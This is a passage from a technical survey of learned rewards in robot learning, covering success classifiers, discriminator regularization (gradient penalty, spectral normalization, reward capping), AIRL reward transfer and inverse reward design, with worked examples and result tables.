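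Other builders freeze the classifier and try to find its errors beforehand. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, in which a person steers the robot through the task and presses a button at the moment of success. For some tasks, the team also recorded extra images of the kinds the classifier had got wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts this manual correction with VICE, which supplies negative examples automatically. *PAKT* (2026) uses a similar method to HIL-SERL for four assembly tasks, with a separate classifier for each, and gives a reward of 1 only if the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. With this threshold, the robot gains nothing from moderately high scores, but it still gets the full reward if the classifier confidently mistakes failure for success.

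A frozen classifier can also fail because the room changes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, let theirs learn from a supervisor who confirms successes during training. Confirmed images become positives and all others provisional negatives, so the classifier's own verdict can never turn an image into a positive. Several further rules slow down changes to the reward:

- Without a confirmation, the classifier must exceed 0.95 on two successive images before the robot is rewarded.
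- An updated classifier replaces the old one only if its accuracy on held-back images, averaged over the two labels, exceeds 92 per cent.
- Each accepted update moves the working classifier only a tenth of the way towards the new one.

In a candy-pushing task where the scene changed twice, the frozen classifier's agreement with the supervisor fell to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing, while the updated classifier's agreement ended at about 96 per cent. These figures come from a single run, and the test images were not kept separate from the training data. The scheme also shares VICE's labelling problem, because it counts a success as a negative if the supervisor fails to confirm it.

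Since 2025, researchers have built general reward models that score a video of any task against a written instruction. These save the work of collecting examples, but they make simple mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the top score to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. *Robometer* (2026) found that the RoboReward model often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object.

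Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what such mistakes do to a policy. A simulated arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's frozen model as its reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the arm also failed by opening the upper drawer more often, an increase of 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent of attempts. With the simulator's true outcome as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

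The untrained policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so this error was not in a region that the policy had yet to discover. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. The new frequency of each outcome is proportional to its old frequency times e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that successes score 0.60, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and all other failures 0.10, with β = 0.5. Successes then rise from 17 to 31 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, because both replace the low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even when they score lower than successes.

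The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so engineers can apply it before training. In a stacking task with three arrangements of the blocks, Luo and colleagues predicted which arrangement would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of wrong-block stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Their repair redraws the images of each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scores the redrawn images, so moving the wrong drawer earns no reward.

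They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with redrawn images | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| True outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

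## Simulated robots: limiting how steep and how large the reward can be

The gradient penalty that helped stabilize VICE for the robot hand comes from image generation, where training stalled when discriminators separated real from generated images too well. Imitation learning researchers adopted it along with other limits on the slope and size of the reward, and tested these limits mostly on simulated walking robots. Limiting the slope also restricts what a discriminator can output where there is no data.

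### When the discriminator is perfect

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that when real and generated samples don't overlap at all, there is a discriminator that outputs 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one, and is flat around both. An image generator learns by following the discriminator's slope, so it can't learn from a flat one.

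This lack of overlap is common. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) compares the two sets to two lines in three-dimensional space, which hardly ever meet. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) adds that training on a finite number of samples inevitably makes the ideal discriminator flat.

Arjovsky and Bottou also tested this by training an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing it, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images were very good. In the best case, the slope available to the generator shrank about 100,000-fold within 4,000 steps.

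GAIL doesn't use the discriminator's slope to train the policy, but the same problem arises because a near-perfect discriminator gives the policy almost no reward for anything it does.

In the running robot example, suppose now that speeds hardly vary. The expert always runs at 4.9 to 5.1 m/s and the policy at 2.9 to 3.1 m/s. A discriminator is perfect if it outputs 1 in the upper range and 0 in the lower one. Its loss is the same whether its output jumps from 0 to 1 at 3.2 m/s or at 4.8 m/s. If the jump is at 4.8 m/s, a policy that speeds up from 3 to 4 m/s gets no more reward than before.

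### A score with a limited slope

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance the policy's samples would have to move to match the expert's. In the example it is 2 m/s, and it shrinks as soon as the policy speeds up, whether or not the two ranges overlap.

To compute it, a network f gives every sample a score, and training makes the expert's average score exceed the policy's by as much as possible. The scores must obey one condition:

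|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k‖x − y‖, with k = 1.

A function that meets this condition has a Lipschitz constant of at most k, so it never changes by more than k per unit of distance. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that such a network is no longer a classifier, because its output can be any real number. It is usually called a critic, but it is unrelated to the critic in reinforcement learning.

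In the running example, the best f rises by exactly 1 for every extra metre per second between 2.9 and 5.1 m/s, so any increase in speed within that range earns the policy more reward. Above 5.1 m/s there are no samples, and f may keep rising, level off or fall, provided its slope stays between −1 and 1.

The first Wasserstein networks enforced the condition by clipping every weight to a narrow range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that this can lead to undesired behaviour and proposed the gradient penalty instead. It adds a term to the loss:

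λ · average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)², where x̂ = u·x_E + (1 − u)·x_π.

Here ‖∇f(x̂)‖ is the slope at x̂ in the steepest direction, k is the target slope, usually 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The point x̂ is a random point on the straight line between an expert sample x_E and a policy sample x_π. In the running example, every such point lies between 2.9 and 5.1 m/s, so the penalty never acts at 9 m/s. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* makes the general objection that the penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves much of the space unexamined.

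The formula also pushes gentle slopes up towards k. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) therefore penalizes only slopes above 1 and reports more stable training and less sensitivity to λ.

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed spectral normalization, which acts on the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and spectral normalization divides that matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After that, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU and tanh units can't either, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This bound holds for every input, including a speed of 9 m/s.

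In practice, a discriminator may exceed the limit on steepness. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* that standard methods failed to enforce the limit in their experiments, while their own method succeeded. They describe their images only as competitive, however, so good results don't prove that a discriminator stays within the limit.

### What the limit promises away from the data

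If the reward r has a Lipschitz constant of k, its value at a distance d from a point x₀ differs from r(x₀) by at most kd. For example, if 5 m/s scores 2 and k is 1, the score at 9 m/s must lie between −2 and 6. The ideal logit at 9 m/s in the original running example was 10, so the limit reduces the possible error. But it still allows scores both above and below 2, and only a score below 2 would keep the policy from running too fast.

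A smaller k doesn't necessarily change which behaviour earns the most reward. Dividing the old logit 2x − 8 by 2 gives x − 4, which has a slope of 1. The scores at 3, 5 and 9 m/s are now −1, 1 and 5 instead of −2, 2 and 10. All the differences have halved, including the useful one between 3 and 5 m/s, but a policy fully trained on the frozen reward would still run as fast as its motors allow. The limit does rule out a tall, narrow peak close to the data. It also slows the growth in logits that Hein and colleagues predict for ReLU networks, but a logit that rises by 1 per unit of distance still has no upper bound.

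Distances also grow with the number of state and action values. Researchers usually rescale each value to a standard deviation of 1. Hopper has 14 values and Humanoid has 393. If every value differs by one standard deviation, the distance is √14 ≈ 3.7 for Hopper and √393 ≈ 19.8 for Humanoid. With k = 1, a logit could change by 19.8 over the Humanoid distance, enough to take D from 0.0001 to 0.9999.

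The penalty's effect also depends on which output it acts on. If it limits the slope of the logit, log D and −log(1 − D) stay within the same limit, because neither changes faster than the logit. If it limits the slope of D, the slope of the reward −log(1 − D) can exceed that limit by a factor of 1/(1 − D), which is 100 at D = 0.99. Published studies have used both versions.

### Does imitation need the gradient penalty?

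In 2020 the answer seemed to be yes, at least for off-policy training, where the learner stores past experience and reuses it many times. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) trained simulated robots on up to ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 state–action pairs. They kept GAIL's ordinary classifier and borrowed only the penalty, applying it to the slope of D.

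Without the penalty, the policies earned hardly any task reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly in two of three environments. Label smoothing, which adds noise to the "expert" labels, helped considerably more, but the policies still fell far below the expert with either method. With the penalty, the policies came close to the expert, and label smoothing added little. The penalty made a large difference on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum. Penalizing only slopes above the target worked about as well as the original formula.

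In on-policy training, however, which uses only fresh experience, as the original GAIL does, the policies could learn without the penalty. With it, they reached their best performance sooner on Hopper, Walker and the Humanoid, but later on Ant and HalfCheetah.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how the critic, which predicts future reward, learns. The original GAIL estimates future reward from complete runs, so one sharp peak in the reward averages out. An off-policy critic learns largely from its own predictions for the next step, so a peak in the reward becomes a peak in those predictions, and the policy moves towards it. Smoothing the critic alone was not enough to prevent this.

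Their theory also describes how errors in the slope build up over time. Suppose that one step of the environment and the policy can widen a small difference between two states by at most a factor c. If the reward changes by at most k per unit of distance along the policy's path, the total discounted reward changes by at most

k(1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = k/(1 − γc).

With γ = 0.99, this is about 9k for c = 0.9 and 100k for c = 1. Above c ≈ 1.01 there is no limit, and a robot losing its balance can easily exceed that value. The bound that Blondé and colleagues published is smaller, about 7k for c = 1, because their proof adds the squares of the slopes instead of the slopes. A state that never changes is a counterexample to the published bound, since it collects the same reward forever and its total reward has a slope of 100k. Their conclusion that a smooth reward can still produce a very steep critic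 is unaffected.

They also tried applying the penalty at points scattered around the expert's samples and, in another variant, around the policy's. The noise had a standard deviation of about 3.2 in measurements clipped to between −5 and 5, so these variants covered much more of the space beyond the data than the straight lines do. Both made training work in almost every environment, but the straight lines gave better and steadier results on all the harder tasks. Blondé and colleagues suggest that smoothing along these lines makes the reward rise gradually from the policy's behaviour to the expert's. Concentrating the limit between the two data sets therefore worked best for learning, although it constrains the reward least in the regions outside them.

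Finally, they multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks where the slope of D is far from its target, to discourage the policy from entering regions where the limit on the slope fails. This improved results clearly on HalfCheetah and mildly elsewhere. The factor was usually close to 1 even before the policy was rewarded for keeping it high, which suggests that the penalty mostly kept the slope near its target along the policy's own path.

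A year later, Orsini and colleagues tested the claim in a much larger comparison. Blondé and colleagues had used one main configuration, whereas Orsini and colleagues drew settings at random, first varying 57 of them in more than 120,000 training runs and then 43 in more than 250,000. Half of the ten tasks involved walking, and the other half used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. They scored each configuration by its average return throughout training, which favours fast learners, and compared options by the 95th percentile of these scores, roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

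The study compared seven regularizers, which are techniques that stop a discriminator from fitting its data too closely. Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse and matched two standard methods not designed for adversarial training: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Positive-unlabelled learning, an entropy bonus that favours outputs near 0.5, and using no regularizer all did less well, but these three options improved when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy.

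In a final round with the best settings and 30 runs per task, regularizers made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. These include all the off-policy tasks from the 2020 study except the double pendulum, so the penalty turned out not to be necessary on those tasks. Regularizers helped on the Humanoid and the hand tasks. With human demonstrations, positive-unlabelled learning did better than spectral normalization.

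The success of dropout and slow learning suggests that the main benefit comes from keeping the discriminator from becoming perfect, and that limiting its slope is one of several ways to do so. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because weight decay also tends to reduce the slope. The distinction matters where there is no data, because spectral normalization limits the reward everywhere, whereas a slowly trained discriminator may perform just as well on the task with no known limit on its output there.

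### Capping the reward

Engineers can also limit the reward itself. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, with random ones. The deterministic policies needed about a tenth as much experience, but more than 36 per cent of their training runs failed, while all the runs with random policies succeeded. Each method had 11 runs on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker.

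In four of the 11 Walker runs with the paper's most advanced deterministic method, the policy updates became enormous. The reward was −log(1 − D), which goes to infinity as D approaches 1, and D came very close to 1 in several runs. According to the paper's text, this was D on the expert's demonstrations, but according to a figure caption, it was D on the policy's behaviour. If the text is right, this is another case of a perfect discriminator, but if the caption is right, failing policies were receiving very high rewards.

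Wang and colleagues' remedy, CREDO, caps the reward at 5, which −log(1 − D) reaches at D = 0.993. With the cap, failures became much rarer and learning stayed fast. They also argue that the logit is a safer reward, because D has to be closer to 1 before the logit passes the same cap. But at a cap of 5 the threshold is 0.99331 for the logit and 0.99326 for −log(1 − D), so this can't make the logit much safer. Orsini and colleagues found that capping helped FAIRL a great deal, but brought only small gains for −log(1 − D) and none for the logit or log D.

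A cap reduces the reward for going beyond the data, but doesn't reverse it. The table applies three rewards to the original running example, in which the logit is 2x − 8. The last row uses a formula called DAIL.

| Reward | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 10.00 |
| −log(1 − D), capped at 5 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 5.00 |
| DAIL | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

With the cap, the reward stops rising at about 6.5 m/s. A policy trained on a frozen version would get no extra reward for running faster than that, or for slowing down to 5 m/s. All three rewards increase with D, so none can correct a discriminator that scores 9 m/s too highly.

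### Pulling the discriminator towards one half

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) treats the policy and discriminator as a physical system that should settle where the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5. The paper shows that GAIL doesn't settle there. GAIL also rewards the policy for varying its actions, which helps it explore, but this bonus pushes the policy away from the expert even after a perfect match.

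Control theory offers corrections that hold a system at a chosen point. Luo and colleagues designed one for the discriminator and one for the policy, and proved that together they make the system stable if each episode lasts a single step. The policy's correction requires knowing how likely the expert is to take each action, which is what the policy is meant to learn. The practical method therefore corrects only the discriminator, and no proof covers this version. The correction subtracts (w/2)(D − ½)² from the discriminator's objective, averaged over the expert's and the policy's samples, where D is the discriminator's output and w sets the strength of the correction.

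In their tests on five simulated robots, the correction reduced the swings in performance during training. They added it to DAC, with four demonstrations and five runs per task. Training was about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and the swings on Ant were about a tenth as large. With the original GAIL, the correction raised the average return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411 (the expert's was 2,408) and reduced the standard deviation from 187 to 21.

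Luo and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the states that the policy and the expert visit. By the end of training, the correction had more than halved this distance on all five robots. This result is more relevant to uncovered regions than the return, because it shows that the policy stayed closer to the demonstrated states. But the distance is an average, so a few runs could still stray far from those states.

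The correction acts only on the data, so in the four-room example it would have no direct effect on the unvisited cellar. In the bathroom, which only the policy visits, a strong correction does some harm. With w = 10, the highest value that Luo and colleagues tried, the ideal D there rises from 0 to 0.35, and −log(1 − D) rises from 0 to 0.43. With w = 1, the ideal D stays at 0. The same would be true of a crash that only the policy has experienced.

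### A reward formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues left the discriminator alone and searched for a better way to turn its logit into a reward. They started with the four known formulas and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones. They trained a policy with each candidate and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's. The best candidates became the parents of the next round. The search covered 200 formulas in three hours, all on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

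r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the logit and sigmoid(x) is D. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

On Space Invaders, DAIL brought the policy's behaviour 20 per cent closer to the expert's than GAIL's formula did. It also clearly beat the older formulas on two other arcade games. On five simulated robots, it had the highest average score, though its median was slightly below the logit's.

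The researchers attribute this to how little DAIL rewards poor behaviour. During training, most logits lay between −1 and 0, and those near −2 came from almost random behaviour. At a logit of −2, DAIL's reward is less than 1 per cent of its value at 0, while −log(1 − D) is still 18 per cent of its value at 0. The upper limit alone doesn't explain the result, because D also lies between 0 and 1 and did worse when they used it as the reward.

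They then repeated the arcade tests with different regularizers, using settings from Orsini and colleagues. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the expert.

| Regularizer | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL won under three of the five. Leaving out Space Invaders, the game used in the search, doesn't change the winner in any row. Spectral normalization, the best regularizer in the 2021 comparison, was by far the worst for GAIL here. This shows that a regularizer that works well with one task and reward can fail with another. It doesn't overturn the earlier ranking, because the games differ greatly from walking robots and the settings were not chosen for the games.

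### From task scores to safety

These imitation studies measured task returns, the spread between runs and, in two cases, the distance from the expert's behaviour. None of them examined the reward in states that neither the expert nor the policy had visited. A policy can earn a high task return even if the learned reward is badly wrong in those states, as long as it never reaches them.

The returns do support a narrower conclusion about safety. When performance swings during training, the policy engineers end up with depends on when they stop, so steadier training makes them less likely to deploy one taken when performance was low. Fewer failed runs would also mean less time spent falling if the training were on a real robot. But the returns still don't distinguish harmful behavior from poor performance.

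A more direct test would freeze discriminators trained with different regularizers and use them to train new policies, as Mu and colleagues did with AMP. The frozen discriminators would not learn from new negatives, so any protection would have to come from the shape of the reward.

The slope limit does offer one guarantee about failures that the discriminator has already seen. Suppose that spectral normalization keeps the slope of the logit at or below 1, a recorded fall scores −3 and the expert's walking scores 2. Every state–action pair less than 5 away from that fall must score below the expert's walking, even if the pair appears in neither data set. For Hopper, this includes pairs that differ from the fall by up to 1.3 standard deviations in every measurement. For the Humanoid, the figure is only 0.25, so a fall in a noticeably different posture may be more than 5 away.

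## Reusing a learned reward in a changed environment

When Mu and colleagues froze AMP's discriminator and trained a new policy on it, the reward failed even though the task and environment were unchanged. Moving a reward to a changed environment is harder. The frozen reward's errors still go uncorrected, and even good behaviour may have to pass through states that were absent from the discriminator's training data. The new policy also starts with random behaviour, which the discriminator was last trained on early in its own training.

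Engineers still want to reuse rewards because a reward can describe a goal rather than the moves used to reach it. A policy that has learned to pass a wall on the left fails once the left side is blocked, but a reward for reaching the far side would still be correct. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for this kind of reuse. They warn that a reward taken from the end of training can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. They therefore also used negatives from the previous 20 rounds of training, much like the mixture of slow and fast runs in the running robot example.

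### Many rewards fit the same expert

Even perfect demonstrations leave the reward partly open. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run the added terms cancel, because the run gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that, so the best policy stays the same. This is potential-based shaping. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues build on, shows that no other added term is sure to preserve the best policy if nothing is known about how the environment works.

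Shaping does no harm until the environment changes. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. The robot starts in S, where button a leads to A and button b leads to B, and it returns to S from either state. The potentials are 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, with no discounting.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press a in S | 0 | +1 |
| Press b in S | 0 | −1 |
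| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Both rewards give +1 for a round trip through A and −1 for one through B, so the best policy under both is to keep pressing a. If the wiring is swapped so that a leads to B, the shaped reward still gives +1 for pressing a, so the robot keeps pressing it and collects a true reward of −1 on every trip. This happens because the shaping is tied to the button. If the learned reward depended on the next state instead, the potentials would still cancel after the swap and the robot would switch to b.

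### AIRL's two-part reward

If the learned function f in AIRL's discriminator can be any function of state and action, then at the ideal end of training it equals the logarithm of the expert's own probability for that action. Such a reward only describes which buttons the expert pressed. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second part, h, has the form of a shaping term and can absorb the shaping. The first part, g, depends only on the state, and it is the reward that engineers keep for the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expected future reward plus a constant. The proof needs four assumptions:

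- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has one certain outcome.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect all states.
- Training has reached its ideal end, where the policy matches the expert and f is correct for every state and action.

Missing data affect the last assumption. In the theory, the expert takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often, so unlimited demonstrations would cover everything the expert could reach. A real set of demonstrations covers far less, and the theorem doesn't determine g elsewhere.

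If a crash ends the episode, the undetermined constant can also affect whether crashing earns a higher return than continuing, as the offset did in the driving simulations. A reward can therefore satisfy the theorem and still need a safety correction in the new environment.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested the split on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting from one state earned 1 and acting from any other earned 0. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state–action version learned a shaped one. When they replaced the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, but one trained on the state–action reward did only slightly better than random. Thin data coverage is unlikely to explain this failure with so few states, so the result is good evidence that shaping alone can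 ruin a transfer.

In the first of two larger tests, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right of it in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. With state–action rewards, the point went back to the old path, which was now blocked. A GAIL policy transferred directly to the new maze scored −29.9, and GAN-GCL, a related method that evaluates whole runs instead of single steps, scored about −41. Scores closer to zero are better.

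In the second test, a four-legged ant learned to run forward, then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 with the true reward. The GAIL policy scored −58.8 and GAN-GCL about −44, and neither moved the ant forward.

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Qureshi, Yip and Boots repeated both tests with their own version of AIRL and added a new method, EAIRL. EAIRL replaces h with an estimate of empowerment and also trains the policy to seek empowerment. Empowerment measures how strongly the agent's actions can influence what happens next. The method is meant to keep the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly while the reward is still being learned. The table gives average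 scores over five runs.

| Reward used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 433 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | 176 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46 |
| EAIRL, state and action | −7.01 | 348 |

The two studies' results for AIRL agree closely. The state-only reward clearly transferred better than the state–action reward, but in both studies the ant trained with it reached only about 41 per cent of the score it got with the true reward.

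Qureshi and colleagues attribute the gap to a penalty in the ant's true reward for large forces at the joints. A state-only reward cannot include this penalty because it depends on the action. Without it, the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. More data would not help, because the learned reward does not take the action as an input. On a real robot, large forces could damage the machine or injure someone.

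A state-only reward also made imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues measured a score of 892 with the state-only reward and 1,840 with the state–action reward.

EAIRL's result is consistent with another theorem from the AIRL paper, which states that a reward valid under *all* changes to the environment must depend only on the state. Each test made only one change, and a reward can remain valid under one change without being valid under all of them. The swapped buttons would be a harder test for EAIRL, because there the same action has the opposite effect.

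The shape of the reward could also have helped. In the maze and ant tests, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g, which cannot form an isolated false peak. A reward that keeps rising with speed is correct for an ant that should run forward as fast as possible, although it would be wrong for the robot that should run at 5 m/s. Qureshi and colleagues used a small ReLU network for the reward and got nearly the same share of the true-reward score, so linearity was probably not essential.

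### Is the reward at fault, or the training?

Later attempts to reproduce the transfers had mixed results. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) trained AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. The state-only reward transferred to the changed maze, though results varied widely over ten runs. The reward did not transfer to the disabled ant.

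At least part of the failure came from the search for a good policy, so it doesn't prove that the reward was wrong. Arnob retrained the policy from the first environment instead of training a new one, and notes that such a policy explores little. With the same reward, starting each maze episode from a random point along an earlier policy's route made the scores higher and steadier.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two causes. Both report the same five transfers: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant and one to an ant with legs twice as long. They learned the reward with either SAC or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses only fresh experience, and then trained the new policy with either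 algorithm. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and performed close to SAC with the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tested six versions of each reward from the last million training steps. All of them transferred well, so the result didn't depend on happening to stop training at a good point.

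The explanations are weaker than the experiments. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* blames SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions and adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the original environment. But AIRL's logit already contains −log π(a|s), which is also an entropy bonus. A policy trained with PPO therefore receives one bonus and a policy trained with SAC receives two, so the theory, which compares training with and without a bonus, doesn't describe the experiment.

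*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the problem to noise from reweighting old actions by how likely the current policy is to take them. The usual SAC update doesn't use these weights. Stored experience could plausibly harm the reward in some other way, but neither paper isolates the cause.

Both papers also replace AIRL's condition that all states are linked. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each state under the best policy. The new condition is that P minus the identity matrix has rank one less than the number of states. Zhang and colleagues show that links are not enough with an example of three states. The middle state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the outer two lead only to themselves. All three are linked, but the average movements don't determine the reward.

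The rank condition isn't enough either. Suppose a robot moves between a red room and a blue room by pressing one of two buttons, each of which sends it to a random room. The rank is 1, as the condition requires, and the rooms are linked. But the expert's choice of button has no effect, so we can't tell from it which room the expert prefers. That preference matters if each button leads to a particular room in the new environment.

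Behaviour reveals a reward only where the expert's choices change what happens. AIRL's theorem avoids this problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Under that assumption, the three-state counterexample no longer applies if each move from the middle state is a separate action. AIRL can still recover the reward when outcomes are random, as it did in the 16-state test, where each action led to a different probability distribution over next states.

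Zhang and colleagues prove that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. Their proof fills P with random numbers, so almost any state can lead to any other. In a real maze, each position leads only to its neighbours, so the proof can't support their conclusion that failed transfers come from the training algorithm and not from AIRL itself. The experiments do show that the algorithm affects transfer, but the environment can too, as in the example with the two buttons.

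### Ambiguity and missing data

A transferred reward can be wrong because several rewards explain the same behaviour, or because the data never covered the relevant states. These two problems look alike in the agent's behaviour but need different remedies.

More demonstrations from the same environment cannot remove the ambiguity. In the three-state example, the true reward and the shaped reward explain a million recordings with the original wiring equally well. A few recordings with the swapped wiring would distinguish them, because an expert who now presses b must be aiming for A. Zhang and colleagues' review of related work lists several studies of which rewards can be identified from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) gave conditions for recovering a state-only reward when the expert also values varied actions, and Rolland and colleagues (2022) extended these results to several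 experts.

More data from the same environment can improve thin coverage if that environment contains the missing states. If the training building has a cellar, longer exploration will reach it. An engineer can test for thin coverage by training several rewards separately, then retraining them on twice the data and checking whether they disagree less about the new environment. If their disagreement shrinks, coverage was at least part of the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rewards are correct, since similar networks can make the same mistake.

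In a third situation, the missing state doesn't exist in the training environment, so collecting more data there cannot help, even though missing data caused the problem. Inverse reward design addresses this case.

### Inverse reward design and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and grass. The engineer writes a reward for these terrains and tests it only where there are no others. When the robot later encounters lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless output, the reward for lava is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

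Their remedy treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and takes into account where the engineer tested it. Suppose that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Write w̃ for the engineer's weights and φ̃ for the average features of the robot's routes when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the true weights are w is then proportional to

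P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before seeing the engineer's reward, β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every possible design look good. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight cancels from every term except P(w). The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the engineer's reward, however carefully the engineer tuned the other weights.

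The robot still has to choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose each dirt cell scores −1. A detour crosses ten dirt cells, and a shortcut crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells. The robot draws three possible rewards for a lava cell: −20, 0 and +20. On average the shortcut scores −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that plans with the average drives through the lava. Under the worst of the three rewards, the shortcut scores −44 and the detour still scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

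They tested this in grid worlds whose training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and whose test maps included 5 per cent lava. The uncertain robot touched lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking. Two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

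In harder versions, the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements per cell. Inverse reward design still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of those measurements. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava cells as "target" before the robot considered its uncertainty. A discriminator could have the same problem if an early layer makes an unfamiliar state look like expert data, because uncertainty about the later weights may not reveal the error.

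The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for the rewards. The researchers got the best results by comparing each route with the average route from training, but they expect the right reference point to vary with the situation. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to work out the probabilities.

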